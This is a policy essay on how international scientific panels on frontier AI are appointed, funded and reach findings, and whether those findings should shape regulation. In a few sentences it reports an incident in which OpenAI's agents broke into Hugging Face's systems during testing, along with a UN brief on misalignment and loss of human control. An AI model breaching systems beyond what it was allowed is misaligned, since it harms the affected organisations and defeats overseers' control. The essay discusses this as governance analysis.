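# Whether international scientific advisory bodies on frontier AI should shape regulation

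## What the AI panels are and what is in dispute

International scientific advisory bodies on frontier AI are groups of experts whom governments appoint to judge what research shows about the most capable AI systems. The two main ones are recent. Governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025, and the Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, and people disagree about whether their findings should shape regulation. Supporters think governments need a shared account of the evidence before they can regulate sensibly. Some opponents expect such panels to push towards regulation and alarm the public. Other critics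 object that waiting for experts to agree delays rules that people already need.

### Terms and neighbouring bodies

The papers prepared for the Bletchley summit define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023). Under this definition, the boundary moves as models improve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, which makes it hard to decide which systems a rule should cover.

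A scientific advisory body, or panel, produces assessments, which are structured judgements of what existing research shows, how certain the results are and where experts disagree. Panel members do not run their own experiments for an assessment. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which assesses climate research for governments. Regulation means binding public rules backed by enforcement. It does not include voluntary commitments by companies, codes of ethics or technical guidance, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts these as "soft law" and treats them as part of AI governance alongside legislation.

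People often confuse the panels with standard-setters and regulators, which work in the same area. Standard-setters, such as the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, write technical specifications that nobody has to follow unless a state or a customer attaches consequences to them. States have done this in aviation, where, as Ho and colleagues note, they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Regulators can compel compliance; the European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents.

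Testing institutes generate new data about particular models, while panels review what institutes, companies and universities have already found. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit, where the UK government (2023) also announced the expert report. Countries and companies at the summit agreed on a plan to test models before and after release, with governments taking part in the testing. Although the functions are separate, staff of the AI Security Institute also serve in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

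### From proposal to mandate

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, deliberately kept these functions apart. They proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, an AI Safety Project to do technical research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to the technology. Their proposed Commission on Frontier AI is the closest forerunner of today's panels. It would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them, which would raise public awareness and give policymakers a source of expertise. They argued that experts disagreed too widely for states to act together. They also argued that some dangers might require international action before they appeared, and that governments could hardly prepare for this without an accepted picture of where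 the technology was heading.

Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission would work. They argued that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 papers that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on for the latest IPCC assessment. Without an established discipline behind them, experts nominated by governments would have little protection against political interests, and broad political representation might make it harder to agree on anything of substance. Ho and colleagues still considered the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but thought the speed of the technology might call for lighter, less authoritative advisory panels. The worry about thin research has since weakened but still applies, as the UN Panel's preliminary report cites more than 380 works, far fewer than the IPCC assessment.

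In October 2023 the idea gained prominent backers in the technology industry. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023), writing with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and had to know what they were regulating, and why, before they could manage it properly. The two men wanted a panel that would gather existing science and not propose policy. Eight days later Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The group of seven included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They limited the panel to safety and security and did not want it to acquire any regulatory or policymaking authority. They also asked it to protect companies' intellectual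 property so that firms would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Assessing the science before making rules would also suit a firm in no hurry to be regulated, though that does not determine whether the argument is sound.

The Bletchley summit followed within days. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair on 2 November, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, was to chair the report. It was to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, without making policy or regulatory recommendations. This became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries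 and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel's wider remit.

The UN moved more slowly. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recommended both a UN process that deeply involved member states, which could take several years per cycle, and a separate body to assess the risks of advanced AI every year. The General Assembly decided the next month to set up a panel. It set the terms on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in their personal capacity. They issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a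 year, with thematic briefs where they see a need. Their work excludes military AI. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs.

Two tracks emerged, but not quite as Carnegie had outlined them. The UN Panel also reports every year, and governments have little control over it. Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some link to governments and that richer ones fiercely opposed it.

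The consensus of August 2025 had broken by February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 names, objecting that the UN had overreached its mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about Russia's nominee. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

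The two panels share some people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims, including the one about the timing of evidence. Agreement between the two panels is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

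### The preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. It concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa's summary to reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." The report called the potential benefits enormous but found that they depend on skills, data and institutions that many countries lack. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. Governments and companies already use more than 40 types of governance instrument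 but rarely measure whether they work.

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The UN Panel's executive summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late, although the panel later also describes early decisions as lacking sufficient scientific grounding. The summary therefore makes a stronger case for speed than the full analysis supports.

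The Panel acknowledged that it could not say with confidence how AI affects jobs, whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It also found little evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice. This is the most awkward gap for regulation, because a panel can tell governments that a danger is growing and still have little to say about which rules would reduce it. The findings represent a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

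The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the page for its *Preliminary Report* that it will publish its next annual report in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the meantime it has issued one thematic brief, on 21 September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The day the brief came out, several Panel members spoke against apocalyptic language about AI. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes one of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

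### Three separate questions

The debate conflates three questions: whether such panels should exist, whether their findings should inform rules, and whether their findings should trigger rules or set their content. Someone can accept the panels and their advice but still oppose giving them any say over the rules. Much of the disagreement comes from people who answer one of these questions and believe they have also answered another.

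The 117 states that approved the UN Panel's members want it to exist, and the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, regretted that there was a vote at all. The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but it had backed the expert report at Bletchley, so its vote in 2026 is weak evidence that it opposes expert panels in general. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, rejects the idea itself, arguing that it would repeat the errors of climate policy.

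Both mandates provide for the panels to inform rules. UN News (2026) describes the UN Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory and its reports as material that governments can use when they develop policy. Britain's representative told the General Assembly that wide use of the reports would depend on trust in the Panel's independence and rigour. The disagreement is about whether understanding should come before regulation, as Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by the United Nations (2026) at the launch, urged leaders to use the evidence to act together "and without delay", and told reporters that governments should not wait to agree on common rules.

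Hardly anyone proposes that a panel should write rules. Suleyman and colleagues ruled it out, and Ho and colleagues gave standard-setting to a different organisation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute nevertheless fears that a panel could come to approve frontier models before they reach the market, and cites the testing agreement that Britain negotiated at Bletchley. However, that agreement concerned testing models, which is not part of the mandate for the expert report.

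People who find the panels too weak want more than advice. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an international agency that would maintain the evidence base and support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, starting with a coalition of committed states. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that the UN Panel identifies private concentrations of computing power, data and talent but fails to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over them.

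Under their present mandates, the panels' findings create no legal duties. A legislature could attach duties to those findings in its own law without changing the panels' powers, for instance by requiring extra tests once a panel reports that models have reached a certain capability.

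## How a panel is appointed, funded and brought to a finding

How far a government should rely on a panel's finding depends partly on how the panel reached it. The IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel go through similar stages, from choosing experts to settling a text, but they differ in who decides the final wording. Governments and scientists have to agree on an IPCC summary, while the chair decides for the Safety Report and the 40 members decide for the UN Panel.

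| Stage | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau chooses | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Open call; UN bodies review; the General Assembly appoints |
| Money and staff | Voluntary contributions from governments | British government and Mila, a Quebec research institute | Three governments, one private fund and a UN secretariat |
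| Outside review | Several rounds, by experts and governments | Specialists, then government nominees, companies and civil society | Wider consultation planned after the preliminary report |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scales | Ordinary words and some forecasts | Ordinary words |
| Final word | Governments and authors, line by line | The chair | The members, by "broad" agreement |

### Choosing the experts

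Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists for each IPCC report, and a bureau elected by member governments chooses the authors from these nominees. The bureau looks for expertise and a spread of regions and disciplines. A government that has nominated authors finds it harder to dismiss the report as foreign or partisan, but it can also decline to nominate scientists whose views it dislikes.

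As chair of the Safety Report, Bengio had authority over its scope and the selection of its writers and senior advisers, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentator's article on his overlapping public roles. Governments nominated a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues list China and India among the nominating countries, but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

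More than 2,600 people applied through the UN's open competition. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, and Guterres then proposed 40. He described the review as independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Ukraine had reservations about Russia's nominee because of a potential conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

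Guterres had looked for members from a wide range of fields. The UN transcript of his press conference on the nominations lists machine learning, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights among them. This breadth affects how much weight the members' agreement should carry, because when 40 members broadly agree on a point about cybersecurity, most of them are trusting a few colleagues who know the subject. The preliminary report covers seven domains, so if each member had worked on only one, each domain would have had fewer than six people on average.

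Four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations. He doubts that the Panel can keep such firms from influencing it, although governments of every bloc wanted it to. But excluding industry altogether would deprive the Panel of expertise, since private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and, according to the Panel, produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

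### Money and staff

The IPCC runs on voluntary contributions from governments, and its authors work unpaid. The World Meteorological Organization hosts its small secretariat in Geneva. Because many governments contribute, no single donor funds a report alone, although the governments that host the working groups also pay for technical staff.

The Safety Report depends mainly on one state. Its 2026 edition names 14 secretariat staff, nine from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, which Bengio founded. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with the chair. Kahl accepts the practical case for the award, since the chair needed writers who answered to him and Mila could employ them. The government prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that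 procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

Resolution 79/325 asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support the UN Panel "within existing resources" when the UN was short of cash. When a reporter asked him in February how an organisation with no money would do that, he answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The Panel's secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors.

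Governments had also tried to limit the UN's influence. Oweke reports that they did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the UN's inter-agency group on AI. They feared that UN bodies competing for mandates and donations would give self-serving advice. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads that office, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat with his staff, who also handle its fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN system.

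As the secretariat's one safeguard for the text, three people from the United Nations University help to draft and edit it. They answer to the Panel on substance and to the university on administration, but must still share their work with the rest of the secretariat. The arrangement protects the drafters from direct instruction, but it leaves them in the same organisation as the fundraisers.

### What the panels accept as evidence

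IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work and may cite only literature accepted before a fixed date. They can use government reports and other unreviewed material if they check its quality. Priority for peer-reviewed work is hard to maintain in AI, because researchers often publish preprints before peer review and companies announce results on their own websites. The UN Panel's reference list contains journal articles, preprints, company announcements and news reports. It also lists at least five works twice, which suggests that the Panel assembled it quickly.

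The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal employment. A global panel can recruit members from countries such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis, but this does not fill the gaps, because the panel can assess only existing research. Governments in poorer countries therefore receive findings that rest largely on evidence from elsewhere.

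Developers also control much of what outsiders can learn about their models. The Panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. If a company publishes its successful tests and withholds the others, even a careful panel that reviews existing research will lean towards the company's account. The evidence can also be skewed the other way, when a firm gains attention by advertising how powerful or dangerous its model is.

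Panels can at least tell the reader where a claim comes from. Bengio and colleagues write that "security analyses by AI companies" show attackers using AI tools, so the reader can discount the claim accordingly. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code, but in that sentence it identifies the source only by a reference number. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, handles this better. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, but also on an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and on wider research.

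### Drafting and outside review

The UN Panel produced its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting in March 2026. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Oweke points out that the members also had to invent their own procedures. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. States could not agree on such rules for the UN Panel and left them to its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

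A panel's wording can affect later laws because laws borrow definitions. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's description of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) referred to "human-defined objectives", and the European Union's AI Act describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's version mentions neither human objectives nor design. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will overlook the people who build the systems.

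Salvaggio's title overstates the case. As he acknowledges, the Panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and it calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". But legislators are more likely to copy a report's definitions than any other part, and one who copied only the definition would miss those passages.

Outside reviewers are there to catch problems in a panel's drafts. IPCC authors send a first draft to experts and a second to both experts and governments. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so readers can see whether an objection was ignored.

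The Safety Report has a shorter process with a wide range of reviewers. Specialists comment on early drafts of the 2026 edition, and a consolidated draft then goes to the government nominees, the senior advisers, some 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies can correct factual errors about their own systems, but they also see criticism of those systems before the public does. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so their protection against pressure is that they can reject comments.

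The UN Panel described its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most outside scrutiny would come after publication. It issued the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates alongside the earlier text. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Lighter scrutiny is reasonable for a quick account of an incident, but a regulator would need to know which kind of document it was relying on.

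### Recording disagreement and approving the text

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the studies agree, then assign a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Readers in different countries can therefore tell that authors who use the same word mean the same thing, although the judgements may still be wrong.

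Without such scales, the strength of a claim can vary within a single document. The UN Panel's summary describes progress in AI capabilities as "in some areas accelerating", its introduction says that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", and a later chapter calls progress "potentially accelerating". A minister's adviser could accurately quote any of these as the Panel's view.

A panel can also explain away a disagreement between studies. The Panel cites an American study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group in selected occupations, so the gap could also come from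 differences in whom the researchers studied and how. The Panel does not discuss this alternative in that passage.

The three procedures differ most in how the text is approved. At the IPCC, government delegates and the report's authors meet to go through the summary sentence by sentence. Any government may object to a sentence, and the authors may reject a change that the underlying chapters do not support. The text passes when no objections remain. Governments accept the chapters themselves without reviewing each sentence.

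Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the summary, because a state that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations. It also lets them remove inconvenient material. In 2014 the draft summary on reducing emissions included figures that grouped greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income. Delegates cut the figures, although the full report kept the material. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

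Neither AI panel gives governments this power. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the Safety Report, although its disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent even his views. The UN Panel's members had "full discretion" over their report's content and affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", which presumably means they were not unanimous. Their statement does not specify how many members must agree before a finding is included, or what happens to a minority view.

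Governments could also comment without being able to delete anything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while states were still negotiating, suggested that an advisory council be able to review the UN Panel's annual report and add footnotes. A state that rejected a finding would then have to say so publicly, and the scientists' sentence would remain. Governments would be less committed to the report than under line-by-line approval, but they would also have less opportunity to weaken it.

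### How one finding reached the summary

The UN Panel writes in its executive summary that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can accomplish "has been doubling every four to seven months", which it attributes to "one study". This claim supports the forecast in the next sentence that agents will soon do work that takes human programmers days or weeks.

The measurements come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimated each model's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR cautioned that the results might not carry over to real software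 work, and horizons were much shorter when models had to succeed 80% of the time.

The Panel took its chart from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends and had fitted lines to newer METR results. The chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, and a shorter one of 4.6 months since October 2024. Its caption explains that the benchmark rates agents by how long a human expert would need for the same tasks, but the caption omits the success rate. It also describes the benchmark as a measure of the "complexity" of tasks, although a task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty.

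The summary keeps several qualifications. It limits the claim to certain software tasks and leading systems, attributes it to a single study and makes the forecast conditional on the trend continuing. It omits that "can accomplish" means succeeding about half the time, and it merges an earlier and a later rate into one range, which a reader could easily mistake for a margin of error. In the forecast, it changes "certain software tasks" to simply tasks that take programmers days or weeks, which also leaves out METR's doubt about real work.

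The range is wide enough that a labour ministry might plan differently for each end of it. Task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Suppose an agent can now do a task that takes a person one working day. In two years, it could do tasks of about 11 working days at the slower rate and 64 at the faster one.

A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues chose a more cautious figure, writing that agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is at least a threefold rise, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months and fits the UN Panel's range. But describing half-hour tasks that agents complete reliably gives readers a different impression than describing tasks that take weeks.

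These omissions do not make the UN Panel's forecast wrong, and not all of them concern danger. The summary also says that self-driving chemistry laboratories increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. The body of the report says that they produced more than ten times as much data, which is a step towards discovering materials but not discovery itself. In both cases the fuller version appears later in the report, but the summary has no references to help readers find it, and many officials will read only the summary.

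Under IPCC rules, the authors would have had to attach a confidence level to such a finding, and reviewers could have asked why a result from one benchmark justified that level. Governments could then have questioned the wording. These checks take years in climate science, but someone who did not write the summary could do a simpler one in days by comparing each sentence with the source and restoring any omitted qualification that changes its meaning.

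### Interests and the independence critiques

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel's documents did not show it to be independent of either industry or states. The Panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers stress that this is "not evidence of capture". Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

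They also object that the Panel played down disputes, although its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute. They criticise it for relying on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", including METR's doubling time for task length, after warning that developers assess their own systems. That example is debatable, because METR is not a developer, although it needs developers' cooperation for some of its work. Their broader complaint is well founded, since the Panel did not explain how it corrected for the origin of its evidence.

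Most of the Panel's eight main findings concern subjects other than frontier AI and catastrophic risk, including unequal access, information and human rights. Tucker and colleagues are therefore less persuasive when they claim that the Panel put those two subjects first and treated existing harms thinly. They are right, though, that the Panel did not say how it selected and ranked its topics, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members.

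They propose five remedies:

1. The Panel should publish its method for weighing evidence and setting priorities, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority views.
2. It should publish summaries and records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert feedback.
3. It should set out competing scientific positions where members disagree, and use calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty.
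4. Member states and the UN Secretariat should require full declarations of interests and details of donations, and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a decision.
5. They should pool the Panel's funding, so that no donor's money supports a particular output, and separate its scientific work from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

Publishing a method and a consensus rule would cost little and answer many of the objections. Detailed meeting records could make members more guarded, particularly those whose governments punish dissent, so summaries without names might work better. Pooled funding depends on states contributing, and the Panel turned to individual donors because the UN's budget could not support it.

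Declarations of interests are the easiest to judge because other bodies already use them. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and IPCC authors declare theirs in confidence to a standing committee. The UN Panel's practice seems closest to the IPCC's. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed measures such as withdrawal from particular decisions. Members also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The public cannot check these safeguards, so suspicion may remain even if they work.

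The European Commission (2025) told applicants to the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act that members must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and that it publishes the declarations online. Bengio also sits on this panel, so he is subject to a public disclosure rule that the UN had not applied when Tucker and colleagues wrote.

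Suspicion about the donors grew in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that an investigation by the British newspaper Byline Times had found close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems fall within the Panel's remit. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A donor with a financial interest in an AI company has a stake in the Panel's conclusions, even if the donor never tries to influence them. Showing actual influence would require evidence that the money changed a finding, a topic or an appointment. The Panel had published its brief on OpenAI's runaway agents four days before the Byline Times article. That counts against the idea that the donors protect the companies from criticism, but it does not rule out subtler effects, such as a preference for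 subjects that interest the donors.

Kahl raises a different problem. Each institution checks its own decision, but perhaps none checks how Bengio's roles affect one another, and no single declaration would solve that. Besides his posts on the two panels, Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. Kahl does not accuse him of wrongdoing. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer the part of the question about declarations of interest and withdrawal.

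Conflicts of interest become more serious once a panel's findings have legal effects. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* warned the European Commission that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the EU panel were not objectively impartial, as had happened in a recent pharmaceuticals case. It also argued that the industry had spent so heavily on think tanks and universities that the Commission could not manage conflicts one by one. If so, a strict ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A cap on those ties, published declarations and recusal from particular decisions would leave more experts available and still give a court safeguards to examine.

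### Whether agreement spreads beyond the panel

Supporters hope that a panel will give governments and experts a shared understanding of AI, which requires more than agreement among the panel's writers. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher listed in Bengio and colleagues' writing group, argued in 2025 that AI policy already has ways to synthesise evidence but lacks a process for forming consensus. A synthesis collects results and describes where they conflict, while forming a consensus requires people who disagree to work out why and accept a common position, or at least agree on what evidence would settle the matter.

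Early reactions to the UN Panel offer some evidence of common ground. Tucker and colleagues criticised its independence but praised its account of how few companies and countries control AI. Bradley McNeil, writing in Tech Policy Press, based his criticism of UN policy on the same finding. People who distrusted the Panel could therefore still use its facts in their arguments. They may well have believed those facts already, so their agreement does not show that the Panel changed anyone's mind.

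Agreement on the more contested questions remains limited. At the launch of the September brief, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times. More evidence will not resolve some disputes, which McNeil describes as political because people have to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk before they can measure it.

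Governments are even harder to persuade. IPCC approval publicly commits states with opposed interests to a text, which is valuable even if their delegates have private doubts. The AI panels have no equivalent. A government can welcome the Safety Report without accepting any sentence in it, and the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, voted against the UN Panel's membership.

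The 2026 Safety Report took a small step towards measuring agreement by using research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts. Forecasts can reveal disagreement, because two experts who both call a risk "serious" may assign it very different probabilities. A panel could go further and ask outside scientists and officials for their estimates before and after they read its report. Estimates that moved closer together, or clearer reasons for the remaining gap, would be direct evidence of a shared understanding.

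## The line between assessing risk and recommending policy

Governments asked both AI panels to describe risks without recommending what to do about them. This restriction follows an older division between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means estimating what harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Risk management means deciding what to do about it by weighing costs, benefits and values, and in a democracy that decision belongs to people voters can remove. The division works only if experts can assess risks without making some of the value judgements that belong to risk management.

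### The two tasks and the mandate

The best-known account of the division between assessing risk and choosing policy is a 1983 US National Research Council report on how federal agencies judged cancer and other health risks. Assessors estimate risk by asking whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose and how much of the substance people encounter. Officials then choose a response. The council wanted agencies to keep the two tasks distinct but saw no need to give them to separate organisations. The European Union did separate them in 2002, when it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks from food and left decisions to the European Commission and member states.

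An AI panel could estimate how many more people could carry out a serious cyberattack with a model's help and how much damage they would do. Whether a government should license such models also depends on what users would lose, what enforcement would cost and how much danger the public will accept.

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that panels keep their credibility when they leave regulation to others. Their main example is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which evaluates doses and effects while other bodies write the safety standards. A contrasting case is an assessment of agricultural science that involved more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. Its reports advocated agroecology and criticised industrial farming, and several countries, including the United States, Canada and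 Australia, rejected the final text. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched positions, so a report with less advocacy might have fared no better. Velasco also heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so the brief's defence of the Panel's design is not disinterested.

A panel with a non-prescriptive mandate cannot write that governments should require tests before release, but it can write that such tests would catch certain faults, miss others and delay a release by some months. Readers can then judge those effects against their own goals. The IPCC describes its work as policy-neutral as well as non-prescriptive. Neutrality is harder to achieve, because a report that recommends nothing can still favour one side through the subjects it covers or the risks it puts first. Velasco and colleagues accept that scientific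 knowledge is never neutral, yet they still want the UN Panel's members to "diagnose" without recommending anything.

### The argument from inductive risk

Some philosophers of science argue that experts cannot assess evidence without judging what matters. Richard Rudner set out the classic version of this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument concerns what philosophers now call inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

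1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is a moral question, so scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science.

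Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would demand more certainty before declaring the drug safe, because a mistake could kill someone.

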